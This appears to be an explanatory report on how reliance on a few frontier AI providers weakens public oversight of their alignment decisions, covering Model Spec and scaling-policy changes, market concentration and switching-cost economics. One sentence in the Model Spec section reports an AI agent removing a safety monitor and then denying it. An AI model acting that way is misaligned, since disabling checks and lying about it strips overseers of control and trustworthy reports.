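# Public dependence on a few frontier AI providers as a safety and governance problem

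## Frontier providers, alignment decisions and public oversight

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Few companies can build one. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three companies that dominate the field. Governments, firms and individuals increasingly rely on their products. These companies decide what a model refuses to do, what it tells users, when to release new versions and when to retire old ones. Heavy reliance on so few suppliers may make those decisions harder for the public to oversee, which is a concern for both AI safety and competition policy.

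A *provider* develops a frontier model and sells or grants access to it. A *deployer* is an organisation that builds a provider's model into its own product, service or work. For example, a software company might add a chat assistant to its product, or a ministry might use a model to sort its mail.

### How a model reaches its users

Most deployers never hold a copy of the model they use. Their software sends requests over the internet to a model that the provider runs, through an application programming interface (API). Each request contains the user's question, the deployer's instructions, the name of the model and a secret key that identifies the account. The provider runs the model on the question and instructions, sends back an answer and charges according to the length of the input and the answer. In Ramzanali and Wheeler's example, a start-up selling a coding agent or a medical diagnostics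 tool buys access this way because a model of its own could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The provider keeps control of a model after the sale because the model stays on machines that the provider owns or rents. It can retrain the model, put a filter in front of it, retire a version or deny a particular customer access without changing anything on the deployer's side. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool that used its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company behind it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a firm in that position.

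The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can stop improving the model but cannot recall those copies.

Model providers also have suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the industry as a network in which an "upstream" organisation supplies something that a "downstream" one needs for its AI work. Chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC are far upstream. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure offer computing capacity on those chips, model providers use that capacity to train and run models, and application builders buy access to the models. An upstream choice affects everyone downstream of it. Suppose a clinic uses a note-taking product that accesses a provider's model through an API. If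 the provider makes the model more cautious about drug doses, the clinic's notes change, although the clinic has no contract with the provider and may not know its name.

The chain also contains loops. Data from users helps improve the models upstream, and investment can circulate among companies that buy from one another. Google sells cloud computing, develops models and puts them into its own applications. Cen and colleagues argue that dependencies create power because a few organisations with a scarce input can set the terms of access to it. These dependencies are also poorly documented. To map them, the team used software to collect more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations, but the map leaves out private deals.

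### Two alignment decisions

*Alignment* usually means making AI systems act according to human values and intentions. An *alignment decision* here is a provider's choice about what it trains a model to do, refuse or report, or about when it releases, changes or withdraws the model. OpenAI and Anthropic each made a prominent such decision in 2026.

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wanted models to use good judgment where their instructions run out. Much of the revision was rearrangement, and the commentator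 Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

One of the smaller changes is still a useful example. OpenAI moved the Spec's rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from root level, where neither users nor developers can override it, to user level, where a user can set it aside by explicitly saying so. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though he passed on a Claude model's opinion that it made no functional difference. How far an agent may act beyond its task was a practical concern that month. A week earlier, as Constantin notes, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

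The people who decided what went into the Model Spec all worked for OpenAI. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Developers and users then direct the model within boundaries the company has set, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

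Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company used to describe it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that implied promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had moved slowly. The new version turned the most demanding safeguards into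 recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to delay in particular situations, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own.

How much the company gave up is debatable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the previous policy already had a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had thought a pause unlikely anyway, but they still count the change as a loss, because deploying a model in breach of a public pledge would have brought far more scrutiny than deploying one after publishing a report that admits to high risk.

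Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance.

Nine months later, Anthropic voluntarily slowed down. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic made both the February and November decisions on its own authority and could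 reverse either, though someone who regretted the first may well welcome the second.

### What outsiders could do about them

*Public oversight* is the ability of people outside the provider, acting for the public, to learn of an alignment decision, test it, contest it and have it changed. These people may be regulators, legislators, journalists or independent researchers. The four abilities are worth distinguishing because outsiders had a fair amount of some and almost none of others.

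The public was best served in learning what had changed, since Anthropic and OpenAI both published the new text and anyone could compare it with the old one. Neither company gave the public much warning. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, and it published version 3.0 on that day. The published text also doesn't show the whole decision. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec does not cover every internal policy distinction or the details of training.

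Testing means checking a decision against evidence, and here the two cases differ a good deal. An outsider with an API account can put situations to OpenAI's model and see whether it follows the Spec. OpenAI concedes that its models do not fully follow it. Training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own test scenarios for measuring the gap.

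A claim that catastrophic risk is acceptably low is much harder to check from outside, because the evidence includes unreleased models, security arrangements and internal experiments. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions. Version 3.0 of its policy requires outside review only when a report both covers a model able to accelerate research dramatically and omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Williams and Freund write that until there is more independent checking, the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". The rules tightened a little in April 2026, when the trust gained the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the company's version history (Anthropic 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data by invitation in the autumn and estimated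 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Anyone can contest a decision by objecting to it. OpenAI takes comments on its Spec, says it has made many changes because of them, and asked people where they disagreed with the October version. Anthropic drew louder objections. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's stock-market debut, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicised a statement accusing it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The share sale still raised over $81 billion. Anthropic announced a slowdown twelve days later, but it is hard to tell from outside whether the statement played any part in it.

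Neither company's procedure gives the public a vote or a veto over its decisions. Anthropic's trust comes closest to an outside check, but it is only consulted on changes to the policy. According to Anthropic, laws in California and New York and rules under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Such requirements mainly help people learn about companies' decisions rather than change them. Amodei has asked for considerably more: compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", and a bar on training or deploying models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities.

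Without such powers, outsiders have to rely on pressure. They can embarrass a company or persuade a legislature to threaten it. Customers can take their money elsewhere if they are in a position to leave.

### Concentration, dependence and lock-in

A market can have few suppliers without its customers being trapped. *Concentration* is the degree to which a few firms account for the supply in a market. *Dependence* is a user's inability to do without a provider, or to replace it, at tolerable cost and in tolerable time. One common source of dependence is the *switching cost*, what a user must spend or lose to move to another provider. When that cost exceeds the gain from moving to a better offer, the user faces *lock-in*.

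A town with two petrol stations has a market about as concentrated as one can be without being a monopoly, but if the stations are on opposite sides of one road, a driver who dislikes one can use the other and lose only a minute. A company may choose its payroll software from thirty vendors competing hard for the contract. Ten years later, its records are in one vendor's format, its staff know no other system, and the person who wrote its hundred special rules has left. The other twenty-nine vendors are still available, but if the best of them would save the company $50,000 and moving would cost $200,000, the company will stay with its current vendor.

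Some customers of frontier AI providers can switch easily, while others are locked in. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as evidence that customers will leave when the difference in cost is large enough. The same paper lists what holds others back, including accumulated conversation history, links to other software, and prompts and in-house tests tailored to one model. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) identifies another kind of lock-in, "software production lock-in", in which an organisation fits its whole way of making software to one AI platform. Such an organisation might find it very hard to replace the model its programmers work with, even if it could easily replace the one inside its product.

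Dependence can exist without lock-in. If only one model can do a certain job, its users depend on it however easy it would be to leave, because they have no alternative. The time needed to switch also matters. A hospital that could install a substitute in six months is still badly exposed if its current model becomes unavailable overnight.

### The argument in premises

In these terms the worry becomes an argument with four premises:

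1. A few firms supply frontier models.
2. Users cannot leave those firms cheaply.
3. The firms make alignment decisions largely in private.
4. Users and governments that cannot leave monitor less and obtain less.

Therefore, reliance on these firms weakens public oversight of their alignment decisions.

As the petrol stations show, having few suppliers does not prove that leaving is difficult, so the difficulty needs separate evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have a mixed record on openness, since both deliberated in private and then published the result. The argument depends mostly on the claim that captive users monitor providers less and obtain less from them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) builds part of this claim into a formal model, where a deployer with higher switching costs can recover less after a harm. The opposite is also conceivable, because a customer who cannot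 leave has more at stake in what the supplier does next, and a government in that position might respond by passing a law.

The conclusion is also comparative. It is that the public has less oversight of these companies than it would if their users were free to leave, so the argument could succeed even if the public had a good deal of oversight.

The main opposing view is that a few firms are easier to supervise than many, since a government can place inspectors in three companies far more easily than in three hundred. Its supporters can also argue that more competitors would increase the pressure to keep pace, which Anthropic gave as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone.

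## How concentrated the supply of frontier models is

The argument's first premise is that a few firms supply frontier models. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of thousands of tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so the firm with 40 per cent of the market contributes more than half of the score.

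US competition agencies call a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. The market in the example is far above 1,800. The agencies set this threshold in their December 2023 merger guidelines, which still shape their reviews, according to Chambers' legal guide *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

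For a given number of firms, the HHI is lowest when they are all the same size, and that minimum is 10,000 divided by the number of firms. Five firms therefore score at least 2,000, which is highly concentrated. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which Ramzanali and Wheeler named as dominant, were the whole market, the score would be at least 3,333. The minimum is 1,250 for eight firms and 213 for forty-seven. Measured concentration thus depends heavily on which models belong in the same market, and that depends on whether a buyer would accept one in place of another.

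### Who uses which provider

Market-share data are hard to get, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), but there are estimates of chatbot use. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, cite December 2025 estimates from First Page Sage, a marketing firm, which gave OpenAI's ChatGPT 61.3 per cent, Google's Gemini 14.6 per cent and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6 per cent. Those three shares alone produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of about 4,100. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models, and if the two companies count as one supplier, the HHI rises to about 5,700.

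These numbers are a year old and come from a single marketing firm. They also leave out the API business, where deployers buy.

Annual reports give some indication of which AI suppliers companies use. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to search 9,821 reports from UK listed companies. Among the reports published in 2025, 98 named Microsoft as an AI supplier, 47 named Google, 42 Amazon and 38 OpenAI. Various less common suppliers appeared in 154 reports, and 65 mentioned an outside supplier without naming it.

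Microsoft's lead is hard to interpret because a company that names Microsoft may depend on an underlying OpenAI model. The counts are also rough, because only 19.2 per cent of the 2025 reports mentioned a supplier and companies choose what to disclose. A comparison with human labels also showed that about a third of the passages the software had marked as mentioning a supplier did not. Companies do seem to be thinking more about AI risks from third parties or the supply chain, which 12.2 per cent of reports mentioned in 2025, up from 0.3 per cent in 2020.

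### Counting relationships

Cen and colleagues measured concentration by counting the business relationships in their map of the AI supply chain. They started from 36 model developers, ranging from OpenAI and Google to much smaller firms such as LightOn and Krutrim. For each developer and each month since November 2022, their software ran Google searches that combined the developer's name with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition". A language model then read the resulting documents and recorded each pair of organisations they linked, along with the type and direction of the link. The researchers checked 50 of these records by hand and confirmed 45 in full, could not verify four, and found one that gave the wrong status for a deal.

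Google had the most links, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The same five led when the team counted only links for the supply of goods and services, although Nvidia dropped to fourth.

For the part of the network concerned with models, which contains 1,204 companies, the team calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.873. The coefficient would be 0 if every company had the same number of links and 1 if one company had them all. The best-connected tenth of companies held about 85 per cent of the links. Yet the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) was only 0.036, where 1 is a monopoly. That is 360 points on the usual scale, a fifth of the US threshold for high concentration.

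The two figures are compatible. The Gini coefficient is high because most companies have little or no share of the links, while the HHI is low because no single company has a very large share. For example, if 100 companies in a field of 1,200 shared all the links equally and the rest had none, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.92 but the HHI would be 100.

But neither figure measures the market for models. A small pilot project counts for as much as a contract worth billions. The 1,204 companies include buyers as well as suppliers, and each link counts towards both parties. A monopolist supplying a thousand customers would therefore have only half of the total and score about 2,500. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration, which seems right.

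The choice of starting firms also affects the results. The searches looked for deals involving the 36 companies on the original list, so it is unsurprising that the fifteen most connected companies were all on it. An important supplier that was not on the list could easily appear smaller than it is. Among the 36, the largest firms probably look less dominant than they are, because the team capped the number of search results at the same level for OpenAI as for the smallest developer.

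Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, but one of the three measures they cite, the reciprocal of the HHI, points the opposite way from the other two. By their own definition, a higher reciprocal means that the links are spread more evenly.

The researchers ranked organisations in the dataset with SpringRank, which infers a hierarchy from the direction of links and places suppliers above their customers. Among well-connected organisations that supply or use models, the US military came last and federal agencies third from last, with Apple between them. The US government appears in these records mainly as a customer of the industry it might want to regulate. Its low rank does not show whether an agency could change supplier.

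### More developers and lower prices

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent.

The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. Over three years the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight, and a model typically stayed there for only a few months, which is strong evidence of competition. But the Economic Frontier includes cheap models that offer good value as well as the most capable ones, so not all eight developers necessarily supply frontier models in the sense used here. The OECD still describes the market as "highly oligopolistic" and notes that the overwhelming majority of leading models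 come from the United States or China. A government that rules out one of those countries for security reasons has far fewer models to choose from.

Even as the price per token (a small piece of text) falls, a company that moves from chatbots to AI agents could face a larger bill. An agent plans, uses tools and retries failed steps, so it uses far more tokens per task than a chatbot does.

### When a weaker model will do

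Whether the other developers really compete with the leading few depends on the job. For ordinary questions the gaps have been small. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, looked at the LMSYS leaderboard, where people put a question to two models and choose the better answer. The leaderboard turns these choices into scores, as in chess, and the probability that model A beats model B is

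1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

where Δ is A's score minus B's. In November 2024 OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, which gave it a 55.3 per cent chance of winning a comparison. Against the original GPT-4, about eighteen months older and 154 points behind, the formula gives it about 71 per cent. People would still have preferred the old model's answer nearly three times in ten.

Small differences in reliability matter more on longer tasks. If a job has fifty steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about 60 per cent of such jobs, and one that is right 97 per cent of the time will finish about 22 per cent. The two might be nearly indistinguishable in a short conversation. The calculation exaggerates the difference, because real agents can catch some of their own errors, but it shows how one model could be a good substitute for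 another in drafting emails and a poor one in rebuilding a company's software.

Buyers do seem to divide their work this way. The dataset compiled by Cen and colleagues records that IBM, which has its own models, rents OpenAI's when a client's application needs a larger one. IBM can choose among many suppliers for most jobs but only a few for the hardest. If the reports of Lindy's move to DeepSeek are right, that start-up found the cheaper model good enough for its product.

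Concentration matters for oversight because a buyer who dislikes a provider's alignment decision needs another provider to switch to. A firm that uses a model to sort customer complaints could switch if a new refusal policy got in its way, but one that needs the strongest available model for security research would have only a handful of providers to choose from, and they might all have adopted a similar policy.

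### Will the number of suppliers shrink?

A market with several suppliers today might not keep them. Vipra and Korinek predicted in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most advanced models would probably be highly concentrated. At the time, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Vipra and Korinek described the competition as fierce but still thought the underlying economics favoured concentration.

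Their argument starts from costs. Training a frontier model costs a huge amount before the first sale, and adapting it to a particular use costs a smaller amount. Running it for one more customer is relatively cheap. A large developer can therefore spread the cost of training over more sales than a small one. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and answer health questions, so a developer can spread the cost across industries too.

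The market can support fewer frontier developers if the cost of staying at the frontier grows faster than revenue. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computation for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year. Suppose customers' payments leave developers a total of $12 billion a year for training, and each developer must spend $2 billion to stay at the frontier. The market has room for six. If the cost then triples to $6 billion while the available money only doubles to $24 billion, there is room for four. Korinek and Vipra call this a "growing force towards natural monopoly", meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. The force disappears if revenue grows as fast as costs, and they said it was unclear which would grow faster.

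Using AI to develop AI could also concentrate supply. A laboratory with better internal models than its competitors can use them to build the next generation sooner, and so may pull further ahead. But if each improvement takes much more effort than the last, the competitors can catch up.

Low prices are compatible with this pessimistic account. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that, according to many observers, prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Such a developer cannot recover what it spent on training and relies on investors or on profits from another business. Many digital platforms competed this way for years before most competitors gave up and the survivors raised their margins. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, worry that the existing technology giants could extend their power from one layer of the AI supply chain to another. The five largest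 US technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the OECD, and few newcomers could match that for long. The OECD's price index is good evidence of rivalry in 2026, but we cannot infer from it how many of the rivals will last.

Abbott and Marar, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, are much less worried. They argue that data does not keep competitors out. Developers can collect public text, license private collections or generate synthetic data, and well-chosen data is often more useful than a larger amount. Google had far more user data than OpenAI but did not produce the leading chatbot. Unlike a social network, a chatbot also does not become more useful to one person because others have joined it.

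Korinek and Vipra say that network effects are weaker for models than for platforms, and that user data is not the main source of improvement. But free data has become harder to get. They cite a finding that 79 per cent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, which makes licences, and the money to buy them, more important.

The cost of computation is the harder problem for newcomers, and the Mercatus argument is weaker here. Abbott and Marar reply that entrants can raise capital, and that open models and datasets reduce what they need to spend. xAI supports the first point, since it had a model among the top three within seventeen months of its founding. But it was Elon Musk's company, and Korinek and Vipra count its rise as evidence that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Open models greatly help people build applications, but a company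 that wants to overtake the frontier models still has to pay for its own training.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a barrier. Abbott and Marar call an entry cost a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a policy meant to remove it. They allow that a market with few firms may be efficient. That may be a good reason not to bring an antitrust case, but it doesn't cast doubt on the premise, which is only about how many suppliers there are, whether or not they earned their position fairly.

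### Where the premise holds

Dozens of developers offer models that can summarise documents, translate, sort messages and answer routine questions, so supply for these tasks is not concentrated. An organisation can also run some of the open-weight models itself. Ordinary chatbot users are a mixed case, because most of them use the same product despite having many alternatives.

Users who need the most capable model available depend on a few providers, especially for long tasks, where small differences in reliability add up. Governments that will accept suppliers from only one country have even fewer choices. These users do not benefit much when other laboratories catch up with an older model. By the time sixteen laboratories had passed GPT-4, users who needed the most capable model were already buying better ones.

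Customers may have fewer suppliers to choose from than even a short list suggests. The OECD warns that providers may offer their most capable models only to selected customers. A customer that no provider selects has no frontier supplier, regardless of the market's HHI.

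## Switching costs and lock-in

The argument's second premise is that users cannot easily leave the few frontier providers. Economists have studied the same difficulty in markets from bank accounts to razor blades. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* that switching costs arise when a customer has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. The investment may be in equipment or in time spent learning to use a product.

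### Low prices first, high prices later

Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model has two identical firms and one customer, who buys once in each of two years. Suppose serving the customer costs either firm $100 a year, and switching would cost the customer $30. In the second year the rival cannot charge less than $100 without making a loss, so leaving would cost the customer at least $130. The current supplier can therefore charge just under $130 and keep the customer. Both firms foresee this in the first year and compete for the later profit, which pushes the first price down to $70. In general, if c is the cost of supply and s is the switching cost, the price is c − s in the first year and c + s in the second.

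The customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free. Real markets rarely produce this result. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) gives the example of a cheap printer with expensive ink, which leads people to buy a better printer than they need and then print too little. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer 1987) showed that customers who expect a high price later are also less attracted by a low price now, so firms have less reason to offer one. In most theoretical models, switching costs raise profits overall, although Klemperer's 2005 survey found little convincing evidence from real markets.

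A firm that charges old and new customers the same price faces a trade-off, because a high price earns more from existing customers and a low price attracts new ones. Firms with many existing customers therefore tend to charge more, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. In *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs*, Farrell and Shapiro (1988) model a market in which the firm with attached customers typically concentrates on serving them and leaves new buyers to its rival. Switching costs can thus help a newcomer that seeks only new buyers, while obstructing one that has to win customers from other firms.

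The AI market is growing fast, so providers have a strong reason to keep prices low and compete for new users. We would expect the fall in prices that the OECD recorded if switching were easy, but also in the early years of a market where customers will later be locked in.

### Network effects

Lock-in can also come from other people's choices. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) studied products that become more valuable to each user as more people use them. A telephone is more useful when more households have one. A popular computer attracts more software, which benefits its owners indirectly.

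Someone who joined a messaging service yesterday has invested almost nothing in it, but may be unable to leave because all their friends use it. This is a network effect with little switching cost. A company with its own heavily customised accounting system mainly faces a switching cost. It could leave by itself if it paid for the move, whereas the friends would have to move together. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose making their products compatible with others, even when compatibility would benefit society as a whole, because it gives smaller firms' customers access to the same network.

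Switching costs probably matter more than network effects for frontier models because, as Abbott and Marar point out, chatbots lack the network effects of a social network. A popular model does have some indirect network effects, since it attracts more ready-made software and more job applicants who know how to work with it. But an organisation with enough money and time can usually switch without waiting for others to do the same.

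### How much worse a provider can get

Suppose it would cost a benefits agency $600,000 to move its case-handling assistant to another provider, and the agency expects to use the assistant for three more years. Without discounting, the agency should switch if its current provider is worse than the best alternative by more than $600,000 ÷ 3 = $200,000 a year. If the provider is $150,000 a year worse, staying costs $450,000 over the three years, which is less than the cost of switching, so the agency should stay. At $250,000 a year, staying costs $750,000 and the agency should leave.

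Economists usually treat that $200,000 as room for a provider to raise its price, but the provider can also use it up by changing how the model behaves. Suppose a new version refuses questions about disability payments that the old version answered, so caseworkers have to answer them. At $50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 4,000 hours of their time, or about two full-time caseworkers. The agency may complain, but it saves money by tolerating up to that much extra work. If the provider has already raised its price by $150,000 a year, the agency will tolerate only 1,000 hours of extra work.

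The agency would accept a disadvantage of up to $600,000 if the system had one year left, but only $100,000 a year if it had six. An agency that considers only the current budget will therefore tolerate a larger annual disadvantage than one that plans for the system's whole life.

This calculation includes only costs to the agency. If claimants lose money because the new version gives them wrong answers, and the agency doesn't pay for those losses, the agency could tolerate a change that does far more than $200,000 of damage a year.

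Captive customers have some protection because a provider sells much the same model to everyone. A change that annoys a benefits agency may also put off customers the provider still hopes to win. This protection is weak when the change matters only to a few agencies with unusual work.

### What ties a deployer to one model

A deployer builds many things around a model, and some are much easier to move than others. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* lists workflows, fine-tuning pipelines, prompt libraries and software tools. Security approvals and an assistant's stored memory of its users can matter too.

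| What the deployer has | What it can take to a new model | What it has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The text | Adjust wording that suited the old model |
| Fine-tuned version (a model with extra training on the deployer's examples) | The examples, and the model itself if its weights are open | Train a new version if the old provider keeps the weights |
| Tool connections | Its own databases and software | Rewrite code for the new interface and check that the model uses the tools correctly |
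| Tests | The questions and the standard for a good answer | Look for mistakes that the old model did not make |
| Staff know-how | General skill in working with AI | Learn the new model's strengths and weaknesses |
| Security approvals | The description of its own system and data | Have the new provider reviewed |
| Stored memory | The text, if the provider allows export | Check how the new model uses it |

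A deployer can move most of its raw material to a new model, but it often has to redo the work of fitting that material to the model. Good tests are especially useful because the deployer can use them to check whether everything else still works after the move. Without them, the deployer may have to learn about the new model's mistakes from customers.

Features that only one supplier offers are harder to replace. In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, the entrepreneur Messer (2026) compares this to Oracle's databases. Any database can run SQL, a standard language, but many companies also wrote their business rules in PL/SQL, which ran only on Oracle's products. Companies that wanted to leave years later had to rewrite the rules. An AI deployer could end up in the same position by building its agents with tools that work only on one provider's platform.

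An open-weight model removes some of these problems because a deployer can move the same model, including a fine-tuned version, to another host, though the deployer still needs to test it there. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used request logs and performance measurements from late 2025 to compare hosted open-weight models. They argue that the service depends on the host as well as the model, because hosts differ in things like speed, reliability, price and how much text they accept at once.

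Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional costs. A customer who has learned to use two products can switch between them without incurring the learning cost again, but incurs a transactional cost with every switch. A deployer whose staff know two models has therefore already incurred part of the cost of switching between them.

### Learning-based lock-in

Know-how can keep a deployer with its provider even if the provider does nothing to stop it from leaving. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using an economic model with two periods. In the first period, a deployer builds a product on the only available AI model. In the second, a new provider offers an equally capable AI model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

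The deployer chooses how much effort to put into adapting the AI model, and more effort makes a better product, which attracts more use. Let Q₁ be the quality of the product in the first period. The deployer learns from that use, at a rate k, how to get better results from the first developer's model. Let η₁ be the openness of that developer, meaning the documentation, tools, weights and other resources it has made available for adapting the model. In the second period, the cost of reaching quality Q is

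- cQ² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)] if the deployer stays, and
- cQ² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η₂)] if it switches.

Here c is a constant, and η₂ is the openness of both developers in the second period. Since they also charge the same fee in that period, the deployer stays if kQ₁ is at least as large as η₁. Experience makes staying cheaper relative to switching, though it does not make the newcomer's model harder to adapt. The first developer's published resources make switching easier, because the deployer can reuse some of them with the newcomer.

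The first developer therefore has to decide whether to be open. Openness encourages the deployer to build a better product now but makes it easier to leave later. Xu and colleagues illustrate the choice with a maximum openness of 1.5 and a fee of either 2.5 or 0.5. Putting different learning rates into their formulas gives three outcomes:

- **k = 0.1:** Learning is too weak to be worth exploiting. The developer is fully open, charges 2.5 and lets the deployer leave.
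- **k = 0.2:** The developer still charges 2.5 but cuts openness to 0.33 to stop the deployer from leaving.
- **k = 0.26:** The developer charges only 0.5, which leads to so much use and learning that it can raise openness to 1.41 and still keep the deployer.

A very open developer may expect to lose its customers, or it may be confident that their experience with its models will keep them. A developer that is less sure either way has a commercial reason to publish less. This affects oversight because some of the documentation that helps a deployer switch providers can also help outsiders understand the model.

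A law requiring full openness can backfire here. With k at 0.26, the law raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, but that is enough to make the deployer leave in the second period. The developer no longer gains from a low introductory fee, so it charges 2.5 from the start. Product quality in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1, and total welfare falls by about 3 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap". With their illustrative numbers, it occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. Below that range, the law either raises welfare or has no effect. The trap can also disappear if the deployer can carry its experience over to the newcomer's model.

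Xu and colleagues assume that the two AI models are about equally capable, so their analysis fits routine uses better than work that needs the very best model. They also don't estimate k for real deployers, but they suggest measuring it by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then comparing how much work the teams need to adapt that model and a rival to new tasks. The experiment would be well worth doing because the importance of learning-based lock-in depends on the size of k.

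### How often firms switch

The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications. Over the previous year, 11 per cent had switched vendors, 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23 per cent had not changed models. Menlo described switching vendors as "relatively easy, but increasingly rare". The firm invests in Anthropic, which the report identified as the market leader.

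Low switching is weak evidence of lock-in because satisfied customers also stay. The many upgrades to new versions from the same provider already involved some of the work of changing models, since a new version can also break prompts and fail old tests. When a provider retires a version, moving to a rival may take less extra work than usual because the deployer has to test a replacement anyway.

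Menlo also found that OpenAI's share of enterprise use fell from 50 per cent at the end of 2023 to 25 per cent in mid-2025. Market growth can explain much of this fall, even with so little switching. Spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. A provider with half of a $3.5 billion market would have about a fifth of an $8.4 billion one if it kept all its existing business and won nothing new.

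Usage records also suggest that customers tend to stay with a family of models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied data from Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model on OpenRouter, it mostly replaced use of earlier Sonnet models. Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, but accounted for less than 30 per cent of use. OpenRouter's customers can try a cheaper model without rewriting their connection, so that work can't explain why many of them don't switch. They may stay because of their know-how and carefully adjusted prompts, or because the closed models are better in ways that benchmarks don't measure.

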